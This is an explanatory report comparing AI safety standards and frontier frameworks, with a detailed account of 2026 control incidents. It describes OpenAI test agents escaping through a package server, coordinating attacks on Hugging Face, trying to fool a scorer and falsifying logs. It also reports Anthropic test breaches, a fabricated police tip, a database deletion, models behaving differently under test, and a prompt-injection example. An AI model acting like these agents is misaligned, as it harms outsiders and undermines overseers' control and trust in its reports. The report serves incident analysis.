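In some settings, models seem to behave differently when they reason about being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, inserted or removed such reasoning. This changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

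*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark, presents models with hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. This correlation does not establish that suspicion made the model safer, since the more obvious tests may also have been easier. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified the environment as a simulated test and stated that refusing might be correct, but the model carried out the hazardous pouring task anyway.

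Other results suggest a smaller effect. In the test environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, although they may sometimes recognise one without writing so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study which found that such statements made little difference to behaviour. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It is therefore unclear how much recognising a test distorts results in general.

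### What Bloomfield and Rushby think could go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby name three main ways AI assurance might go wrong. It might address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and other stakeholders.

They criticise the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophes caused by malicious users of hypothetical future systems. They also worry that AI that is only fairly good could put people out of work, do those jobs badly and spread mediocre information, all without a malicious user, and that individually minor harms could become intolerable at a huge scale. They recommend an open assessment of hazards across many applications, including typical ones. This is a reasonable complaint about AI safety policy as a whole, but a weaker objection to a standard for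 cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control, as long as nobody presents that standard as covering every AI risk.

Their criticism of the techniques is harder to answer. They write that random testing, red-teaming and similar methods deliver "very low confidence", and that a developer can't reach the reliability needed for extreme risks by doing everyday testing more diligently. They say these methods lack a theory that links a measurement to a useful claim. When an aircraft engineer measures that the tests achieved MC/DC without finding errors, an accepted theory supports the conclusion that the code contains nothing unreachable. No accepted theory supports concluding from 10,000 refused prompts that a model won't help someone make a weapon.

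They suggest surrounding the model with other components. A "guard" is a separate, simpler program that monitors the main system as it runs and blocks anything outside safe limits. At a nuclear plant, for example, a guard can monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling every detail of the core. Guards work well when checking a result is simpler than producing it. For an agent, a rule such as "no connections to the internet" is simple enough for conventional software to enforce, and engineers can assure that software by conventional methods. Judging whether a page of chemistry is dangerous is harder, and the usual guard for that is another learned model, which has the same assurance problems as the first.

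A second, independently developed system can also check the first, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution against assuming that the two will fail independently. Two language models trained on much the same web pages may well make the same mistakes.

They want developers to give the people who deploy a system the reasons for thinking it is safe and the conditions under which those reasons hold. Because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, they also want critics to write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe.

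Both describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and they argue from experience with critical systems rather than from experiments with models. One of their complaints is also out of date. In December 2024 they found no mention of guards in the corporate and national frameworks they examined, but developers now commonly run separate programs that screen a model's answers.

### Adapting the old methods, or replacing them

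Car makers ran into these problems before chatbots became popular. A network that recognises pedestrians also has unreadable weights, and it has no complete specification because nobody can list every way a pedestrian can look. Standards bodies responded by adapting existing methods. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a structured argument that the product is safe, backed by evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. These documents deal with AI that has a known job in a known kind of system, so engineers can still analyse the hazards and limit the damage if the network is wrong. The draft of the new IEC 61508 excludes one class of AI software, which suggests that this approach has limits.

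In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues for extending this approach to AI in general. She borrows from automated driving the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. Without one, she writes, evaluating the risks of a general model is intractable because it has too many possible applications. She recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and advises against methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers devised for hardware parts that fail at random.

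Khlaaf also separates safety from "alignment", the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values. In her driving example, one requirement is that the car gets into the lane it needs for a turn, and a separate safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake or swerve sharply. A car can do what its makers intended and still endanger others, so showing that an AI system follows its developer's intentions doesn't show that it is safe.

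Khlaaf and West write that safety-critical and defence systems have to meet established risk thresholds and that foundation models are "no exception". They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in weaker senses and deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and society decides how much to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks people already accept.

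Safety claims do need a context. A good score on general puzzles is little evidence of whether a model should help select military targets. In a narrow application, testing may even be able to show that a system meets some of the established thresholds. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 trials without a failure would put a safety function below the upper limit for SIL 1, which is a one-in-ten chance of failing when needed. About 30,000 would do the same for SIL 4. Both figures assume that the trials represent how the function is actually used.

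The argument is less convincing for a general chatbot. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military and safety-critical systems, which have a defined function that can fail. A model that teaches microbiology to a terrorist may be working as designed. They reply that the misuse of new technology is not new, citing nuclear proliferation and computer crime. That is true, but governments fight proliferation mostly by controlling access to materials and knowledge, and a safety integrity level would do little to help with that.

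Reliability thresholds are also difficult to apply. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Conventional engineers rely instead on trusted development practices, and AI developers would need an equivalent before they could claim to meet the same level. This supports Khlaaf and West's view that developers shouldn't pick their own thresholds, but developers who adopted an existing threshold would still need a way to show that a model meets it.

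### Differences of kind and of degree

Ordinary software shares, to a lesser degree, much of what makes frontier models hard to assure. Office programs lack full specifications, browsers receive hostile inputs, and any fix can introduce a new fault. The limits of testing are as strict for an autopilot as for a chatbot. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim for conventional programs with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

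Aviation can manage despite these limits because its engineers have evidence besides tests. They can read the code, trace it to requirements and keep the design simple enough to reason about. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal mathematical verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. AI developers design for capability instead, and the resulting weights give reviewers almost nothing to trace or reason about. This difference in kind is why developers can't limit the effects of a change, rule out an unknown capability or remove a whole class of faults. They could do some of these things if researchers learned to identify all the parts of a network that contribute to a capability, but nobody can yet identify them all in a frontier model.

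Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there is no line of code for an investigator to find. Standards could still address part of the problem through better measurement. Li and colleagues propose that developers report how easily models can recognise each test alongside its safety results, so that readers know how far to trust the score.

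## Why do misuse and loss of control fall outside ordinary security and safety checks?

A frontier model can cause harm when nothing has failed and nobody has attacked it. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its customer database (an invented example):

| What happens | Type of event | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a form and pays the wrong customer | Failure | A mistake by the agent |
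| An outsider hides a command in an email, and the agent obeys it and sends out the customer list | Attack | The outsider |
| An employee has the agent pick out elderly customers who live alone, for a telephone fraud | Misuse | The employee |
| The agent can't open a file it needs for a report, so it finds a manager's password and uses it | Uninstructed action | The agent's own choice of method |

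Conventional checks look for the first two. In the fraud, the employee logs in with a valid account, the database stays online and the list is correct, so a functional test would count the task as a success. The better the agent does its job, the more money the employee can steal. The bank might still catch the employee by restricting who can look up customers' ages. The developer of a general model has a harder time catching misuse. If a paying customer uses the model to attack a hospital, the security incident happens on the hospital's network and the developer's systems are intact.

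NIST made a similar distinction at its May 2026 workshop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one category for attacks on AI, where the system is the "object", and another for misuse and malfunction, where it is the "subject". The first includes stolen models and poisoned training data. The second includes a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but also one that invents facts or flatters a user's delusions. MeriTalk reports that NIST may split its incident response guide in a similar way, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on the rest. Part B would then cover both misuse and malfunction, although they call for different safeguards.

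### Control incidents and near-misses

Under the October 2026 guidance from NIST and two other US agencies, the password case would be an "SI control incident" if it was serious enough, because the agent broke its operator's limits though no one told it to. These limits can be explicit or implicit, according to National Law Review, so the bank didn't have to tell the agent to leave other people's passwords alone. An incident doesn't have to involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

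US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The statute also counts violations of security and acceptable use policies, so it could arguably cover many control incidents already. The main change with the new term "control incident" is that investigators have to explain the agent's behaviour as well as the damage to the computers.

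Neither definition requires actual harm. The statute treats an imminent danger as an incident, whereas the agencies call an event an "SI control near-miss" if it did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the bank's agent searched for a manager's password and found none, that would probably be a near-miss.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes deliberately planted backdoors and prompt injection, because in both cases somebody else chose what the agent would do. NIST's plans still include prompt injection, since Raunak and Cihon list it among the attacks on AI.

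The distinction may be hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article by an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. He argues that investigators usually don't yet know the agent's intent and have only its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in having investigators start with identity, but his point seems right. Responders will often have to shut an agent down before they can classify what it did.

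### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented control incident so far began with a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in isolated environments but could install software from a shared internal package server. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the following timeline:

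- **8 May:** During training, an agent with a task it can't complete tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails.
- **26 May:** Other agents succeed. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the package server. An alert the next day leads staff to the run, but they let it continue.
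- **5 July:** After the server stops working, staff discover the intrusion and take the server offline. Cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, using exposed login details and flaws in its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it.
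- **19–21 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had communicated through an improvised message board on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments,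 which other agents often divided up further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the agents could simply have submitted the codes.

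The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither report suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. The investigators also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

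This evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editorial judgments.

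Under the October definitions, the failed attempt on 8 May looks like a near-miss. The takeover of the package server on 26 June was a control incident, even though it happened entirely inside OpenAI. The break-in in July was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An agent that attacked because another agent assigned it the work probably still acted "uninstructed", since the definition covers groups of agents and no operator or outside adversary had directed the group.

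### What ISO/IEC 27001 would have caught

Several families of controls in ISO/IEC 27001 apply to these events, provided that the company includes its research environment in the scope of the certificate:

| Control family | What an auditor would look for | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every person or program has its own login and only the access it needs | Many research workloads shared one login for the package server |
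| Logging and monitoring | Staff record unusual activity and follow it up | The June alert worked, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance |
| Network separation | Systems with different levels of risk are kept apart | The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared server that did |
| Incident response | Staff assess events, contain them and fix the causes | Staff let the June run continue, and testing resumed two days after they took the server offline |

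A competent auditor with no knowledge of AI could have raised every one of these points. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Ordinary security controls work less well when an agent may use a tool for some purposes but not others. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. If both actions go through the same account, the access system can't distinguish between them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a similar problem with monitoring. Installing a package, looking up a login and contacting an outside server each look ordinary, and only the sequence reveals a break-in.

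No control in the standard requires a check of whether the task has a legitimate solution, what the model does when it can't find one, whether separate copies of the model will work together, or what behaviour its training rewarded. In this case, these factors explain much of what happened. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

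According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask several questions after every serious incident, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have gone further under other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause in training. A security team that fixes the flaw and replaces the passwords has done its usual job properly, but the model is unchanged and may try another way out.

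Auditors normally treat log files as evidence, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it appear that the agents had run a different command. All the falsifications they saw were small. OpenAI reviewed the models' cheating and reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may cover different runs or different records. Conventional standards require companies to protect logs from tampering, but mainly with outsiders and dishonest staff in mind.

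### Were these ordinary containment failures?

Some security specialists see little new in the Hugging Face case. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy are new, but that the lessons are familiar, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring logins. One researcher interviewed by Scientific American thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the setup. A compliance director quoted in Newstex's *From simulation to reality* went further, saying that OpenAI did not appear to have taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model.

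The last claim is too strong, since OpenAI did use isolated environments and network restrictions. The rest is largely right about how the agents got out. They used previously unknown flaws, which no company can patch in advance, but physical separation would still have worked. Better handling of the June alert might have stopped the attack before it began.

Anthropic's incidents fit the containment explanation even better. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the test software. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, so attacking the targets was roughly what the testers had asked for. These cases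 may still count as control incidents, because the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error.

AI agents can take unauthorised actions even when no sandbox fails. In July, the UK AI Security Institute disabled some safeguards and deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. According to Eurasia Review, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The tests were designed to bring out the agents' maximum capabilities, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often commercial products behave this way.

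Products can't always rely on isolation either, since customers want agents that can access email, code and databases. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that encountered mismatched login details during a routine task in May. It deleted an entire production database and its backups. The agent had blanket permission to delete things without asking. Conventional practice would have narrowed that permission, but someone would still have had to decide which deletions the agent could make alone.

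OpenAI argues that its commercial products have further protections. In its preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software it uses in production cut the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but the resulting risk depends on the starting rate and the number of uses. If the original rate were 1 in 100 and customers ran a million comparable tasks a day, a hundredfold cut would still leave 100 break-ins a day. (The starting rate and the number of tasks are invented.)

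The containment argument also focuses on protecting the developer's own systems, as ISO/IEC 27001 largely does. In several of these incidents, the victims were outsiders with no part in the test. One was Services Australia, the agency behind the Medicare portal, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. TechRadar also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, which Anthropic said went undetected for 72 days. An outgoing message like that can be sent without breaching the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system, so a conventional security monitor might not flag it.

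## What do the existing AI standards require?

Standards bodies have also written documents specifically for AI, and some include harm to outsiders among the risks organisations should consider. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing the risks of that work. In the United States, NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and a supplement to it, the Generative AI Profile. ETSI, a European standards body, has published security requirements for AI systems as EN 304 223.

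| Document | Whom it addresses | What it contains | How an organisation shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Anyone who provides or uses AI | Requirements for policies, roles, risk assessments and audits | Certificate from an outside body |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI | Guidance on managing risk | No certificate |
| NIST AI RMF (2023) and Generative AI Profile (2024) | The same | Voluntary goals and suggested actions | No certificate |
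| ETSI EN 304 223 (2025) | Mainly developers, operators and data custodians | 72 provisions for protecting AI systems | Assessment under a companion document |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its guidance on risk

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations of any size, including sole traders. An organisation must decide which of its activities its AI management system covers and its role in them, such as producer or customer of AI models. Top managers must write an AI policy and give named roles the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard.

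Most of the planning is about risk. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood "where applicable", and compares the result with the criteria. As under ISO/IEC 27001, it then justifies its choice of controls in a "statement of applicability", and designated managers accept the residual risk. Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity.

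The organisation also has to assess how its AI systems could affect people and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". This goes beyond protecting the organisation's own information. Biological misuse is foreseeable for a frontier developer, since the leading companies already test for it. But the standard sets no limit on how much of this risk is acceptable. The clauses on assessing and treating risk don't name any hazards, although an earlier clause requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue.

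ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on how to manage risk and how much of it to retain. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI. It contains only guidance, so an organisation that follows it can still choose its own risk limits.

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026. The adopted version, ISO's *Information technology* (2026), still has the 2023 edition's number in its title, so the requirements don't seem to have changed.

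### How a frontier developer gets a certificate

A developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which must follow ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). The certifier may not advise the developer on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the developer's internal audits under another name. It can point out room for improvement, but not recommend a specific solution. ISO/IEC 42006 also contains rules on the auditors' technical competence and the length of the audit.

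The auditors begin by reading the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk criteria, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, and records of internal audits and management reviews. One entry in the risk assessment covers the risk that a model helps a user make a biological weapon. Under the developer's criterion, this risk is acceptable if the model scores below 60% on a set of virology questions. The newest model scored 52%, and a manager signed to accept the residual risk.

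Next, the auditors check whether people follow the documents. They might pick three of the eight releases at random, ask for the impact assessment and test report for each, and interview the staff who ran the tests. If the developer released one model without an assessment, a sample of three would miss it five times in eight. If the auditors find the gap, they record a nonconformity, and the developer has to write the missing assessment and deal with the cause of the gap.

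By the end, the auditors know that the developer ran its virology test, compared the score with its criterion and had the right person sign off. They don't have to test the model themselves or find out whether a score of 52% means a graduate with some laboratory training could now grow a virus. Another developer could set its limit at 80%, release a model that scores 75%, and get the same certificate.

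The standard does allow a tougher audit. It requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor who knew virology could object that the questions don't measure practical help. Few auditors are likely to have that knowledge, and the developer may have good reasons for keeping the questions secret. Even if the objection succeeded, the developer could write better questions and again choose its own limit.

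The certificate names the developer, the standard, the activities it covers and the dates between which it is valid. Its main claim is that the developer's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 for, say, "the development and provision of large language models". This can be true even if the developer's model is dangerous. ISO/IEC 42006 also separates the organisation from its product in its insurance rules for certifiers. They need cover for damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational duties under the standard, which, according to a note, is not product liability.

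### Which developers have certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certifier, Schellman, had become the first body with US accreditation for this standard less than four months earlier (Schellman, 2024). Schellman made its decision before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules written specifically for AI certifiers, in July 2025. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for handling risk, including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended." The certificate is reasonable evidence that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but much weaker evidence that any particular test is hard enough.

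Google Cloud also reports an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. Google DeepMind, a different part of the company, develops the Gemini models, so a customer who cares about how Google trains and tests its models would need to check whether the certificate's scope covers that work.

OpenAI lists all three types of attestation. According to *Security & privacy*, its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. The other two types have a narrower scope. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists eight enterprise products. Six of them, including the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models, come under ISO/IEC 27001, the related privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, and SOC 2 Type 2. The remaining two products come under only two of these three.

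OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. That period includes 26 June, when OpenAI's agents took control of the internal package server before the Hugging Face break-in. But the eight products it covers are all commercial services, not research or training environments. The full report, which OpenAI shares with customers, may cover some systems that research and commercial services share. Even so, an auditor could give those products a clean report without examining the place where the agents escaped.

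### NIST's framework

NIST's AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation governs its AI by setting policies and making people accountable, maps the setting in which people will use a system, measures the risks, and manages them by deciding which to treat and how. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls this a functional approach because it begins with activities any organisation should carry out. The advantage is that good governance or protection against dishonest staff can help even against threats nobody has foreseen.

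"Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks" (October 2023) described NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the most ready-to-use starting point for frontier developers, but said this kind of approach made it difficult to set priorities or judge whether the activities covered all the threats. It recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum agree on the most important activities and write a catalogue of detailed controls. NIST already had such a catalogue for ordinary cybersecurity, with about 1,000 controls in 20 families.

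The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for dealing with them. One is easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, information security, covers both attacks on AI systems and AI that makes hacking easier. The profile has no separate category for loss of control.

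The profile's actions are suggestions, so a developer can truthfully claim to use it after adopting a handful of them. The profile also doesn't define how much help with a weapon is too much for a model to give. A buyer who wanted more certainty could write particular actions into a contract, but would still have to decide what result counts as a pass.

### ETSI's security requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more specific about what people have to do. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, announced it the following month, and set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standards. Its 13 principles cover five phases in the life of an AI system:

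| Phase | Number of principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function |
| Development | 5 | Create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls to keep them separate |
| Deployment | 1 | Tell users about the system's limitations and the ways it might fail |
| Maintenance | 2 | Log what the system and its users do |
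| End of life | 1 | Securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when retiring a model |

All five examples use "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard. Other provisions use "should", which marks a recommendation. For instance, ETSI recommends using independent security testers and repeating security testing after a major update, but an organisation can conform to the standard without doing either.

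An assessor using this document could have raised some of the same points about OpenAI's research environment as an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor, such as the shared package server. ETSI also asks operators to watch for unexpected changes in a system's behaviour. But most of the relevant provisions are recommendations, and their examples of causes are poisoned data and changes in a system's input data. The wording would cover an agent that pursues its task by unauthorised means, but an assessor would have to know to look for this.

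ETSI relies on a separate specification, TS 104 216, for conformity assessment. In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that this specification was still in development. That month, ETSI (2026) released a method for continuous, automated assessment because it considers occasional audits no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing.

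### Protecting the system and protecting everyone else

ETSI treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity, and its stated aim is to "help protect AI systems". Ee and colleagues distinguish attacks that have an "effect on model" from uses of AI that have an "effect on world", much as NIST's proposed division separates AI as the object of an incident from AI as its subject. ETSI's standard deals with attacks on models.

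Securing an AI system and protecting outsiders from it overlap in places. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights also protects outsiders. ETSI requires developers to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which arguably include deceptive prompts that get instructions for making a weapon out of a model. But if a user asks for the instructions directly and the model provides them, nobody has attacked the system. ETSI's closest provision recommends telling users which uses are prohibited, which is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack with the weapon.

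The gap is clearer with open-weight models. ETSI requires proportionate protection for weights that could be confidential, but a developer who publishes the weights has given up their confidentiality. The developer must still release a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that people can check that their copy is authentic. This protects users from a tampered model, but it doesn't protect the victims of someone who uses an authentic copy in an attack.

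ETSI is preparing a report that applies the standard's principles to generative AI. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, the report will cover deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright. Some of these are harms to the outside world, but the list does not include biological misuse or loss of control.

Part of the difficulty is that a detailed public document about misuse could help attackers. Ee and colleagues proposed a database of ways people could use frontier models to cause harm, similar to MITRE ATLAS, an existing catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They advised the database's owners to strongly consider limiting public access. A standard for biological misuse would face the same problem if it included the test questions.

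### What these standards are useful for

The standards give organisations a common vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, and ETSI matches its five phases to that standard's life cycle. ETSI also explains how its "developers" and "system operators" correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act. A hospital, its software supplier and the developer of the underlying model can use these terms to specify in a contract who has to test what after an update.

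The standards also make it less likely that nobody is responsible for a task. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top managers to assign responsibility for the management system and for reporting on its performance, and for most of its principles, ETSI names the groups that are primarily responsible. If people act on the reports, clear reporting duties are a sensible remedy for failures like OpenAI's, where the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the agents' message board.

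Another advantage is that auditors already exist. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so certifiers can reuse much of their knowledge of checking records and interviewing staff. They have less experience with AI. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, calls the certification of these systems "a new certification market". Existing auditors are well placed to check whether a developer follows its own procedures, but much less equipped to judge a test of biological capability.

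The Appia Foundation wants to make compliance with general standards easier to check. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in June with 13 initial members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Siemens. Appia plans to publish specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with what assessors need to test against them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's purpose as turning international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use.

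Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence. If a developer shows that its model meets the relevant specification, a bank that builds a loan adviser on the model could rely on that result and assess only the parts it added. But fine-tuning the model or connecting it to new tools could make the developer's evidence out of date.

It is unclear how much Appia will do about the most serious risks. Its executive director spoke at the launch about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs. OpenAI hopes to contribute lessons from testing frontier models. It argues that evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its capabilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. With that information, an outsider could begin to judge what the hypothetical developer's 52% in virology means, though someone would still have to decide whether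 60% is the right limit.

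## How do the developers' own safety frameworks compare with risk management standards?

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to decide which dangers matter and how much risk to accept. Frontier developers have published some of their decisions on both in frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the 12 frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither.

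### From a threat to a release decision

The core of a framework is usually a set of "if-then" commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a company that watches for a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company must add protections if a model can do this, but avoids the expense otherwise.

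OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its 2025 version, shows the whole sequence. For a risk such as biological misuse, it works roughly like this:

1. *Threat.* OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
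2. *Capability threshold.* OpenAI describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, mostly in words. One of its few numerical thresholds concerns AI that improves itself. It requires a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
3. *Evaluation.* Staff test the model, using several methods to draw out abilities that a simple question might miss, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
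4. *Safeguards.* Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Against misuse, OpenAI aims to make the model resist attempts to get around its refusals, to detect harmful use, and to restrict some access to vetted users. At the High level it also requires independent security audits.
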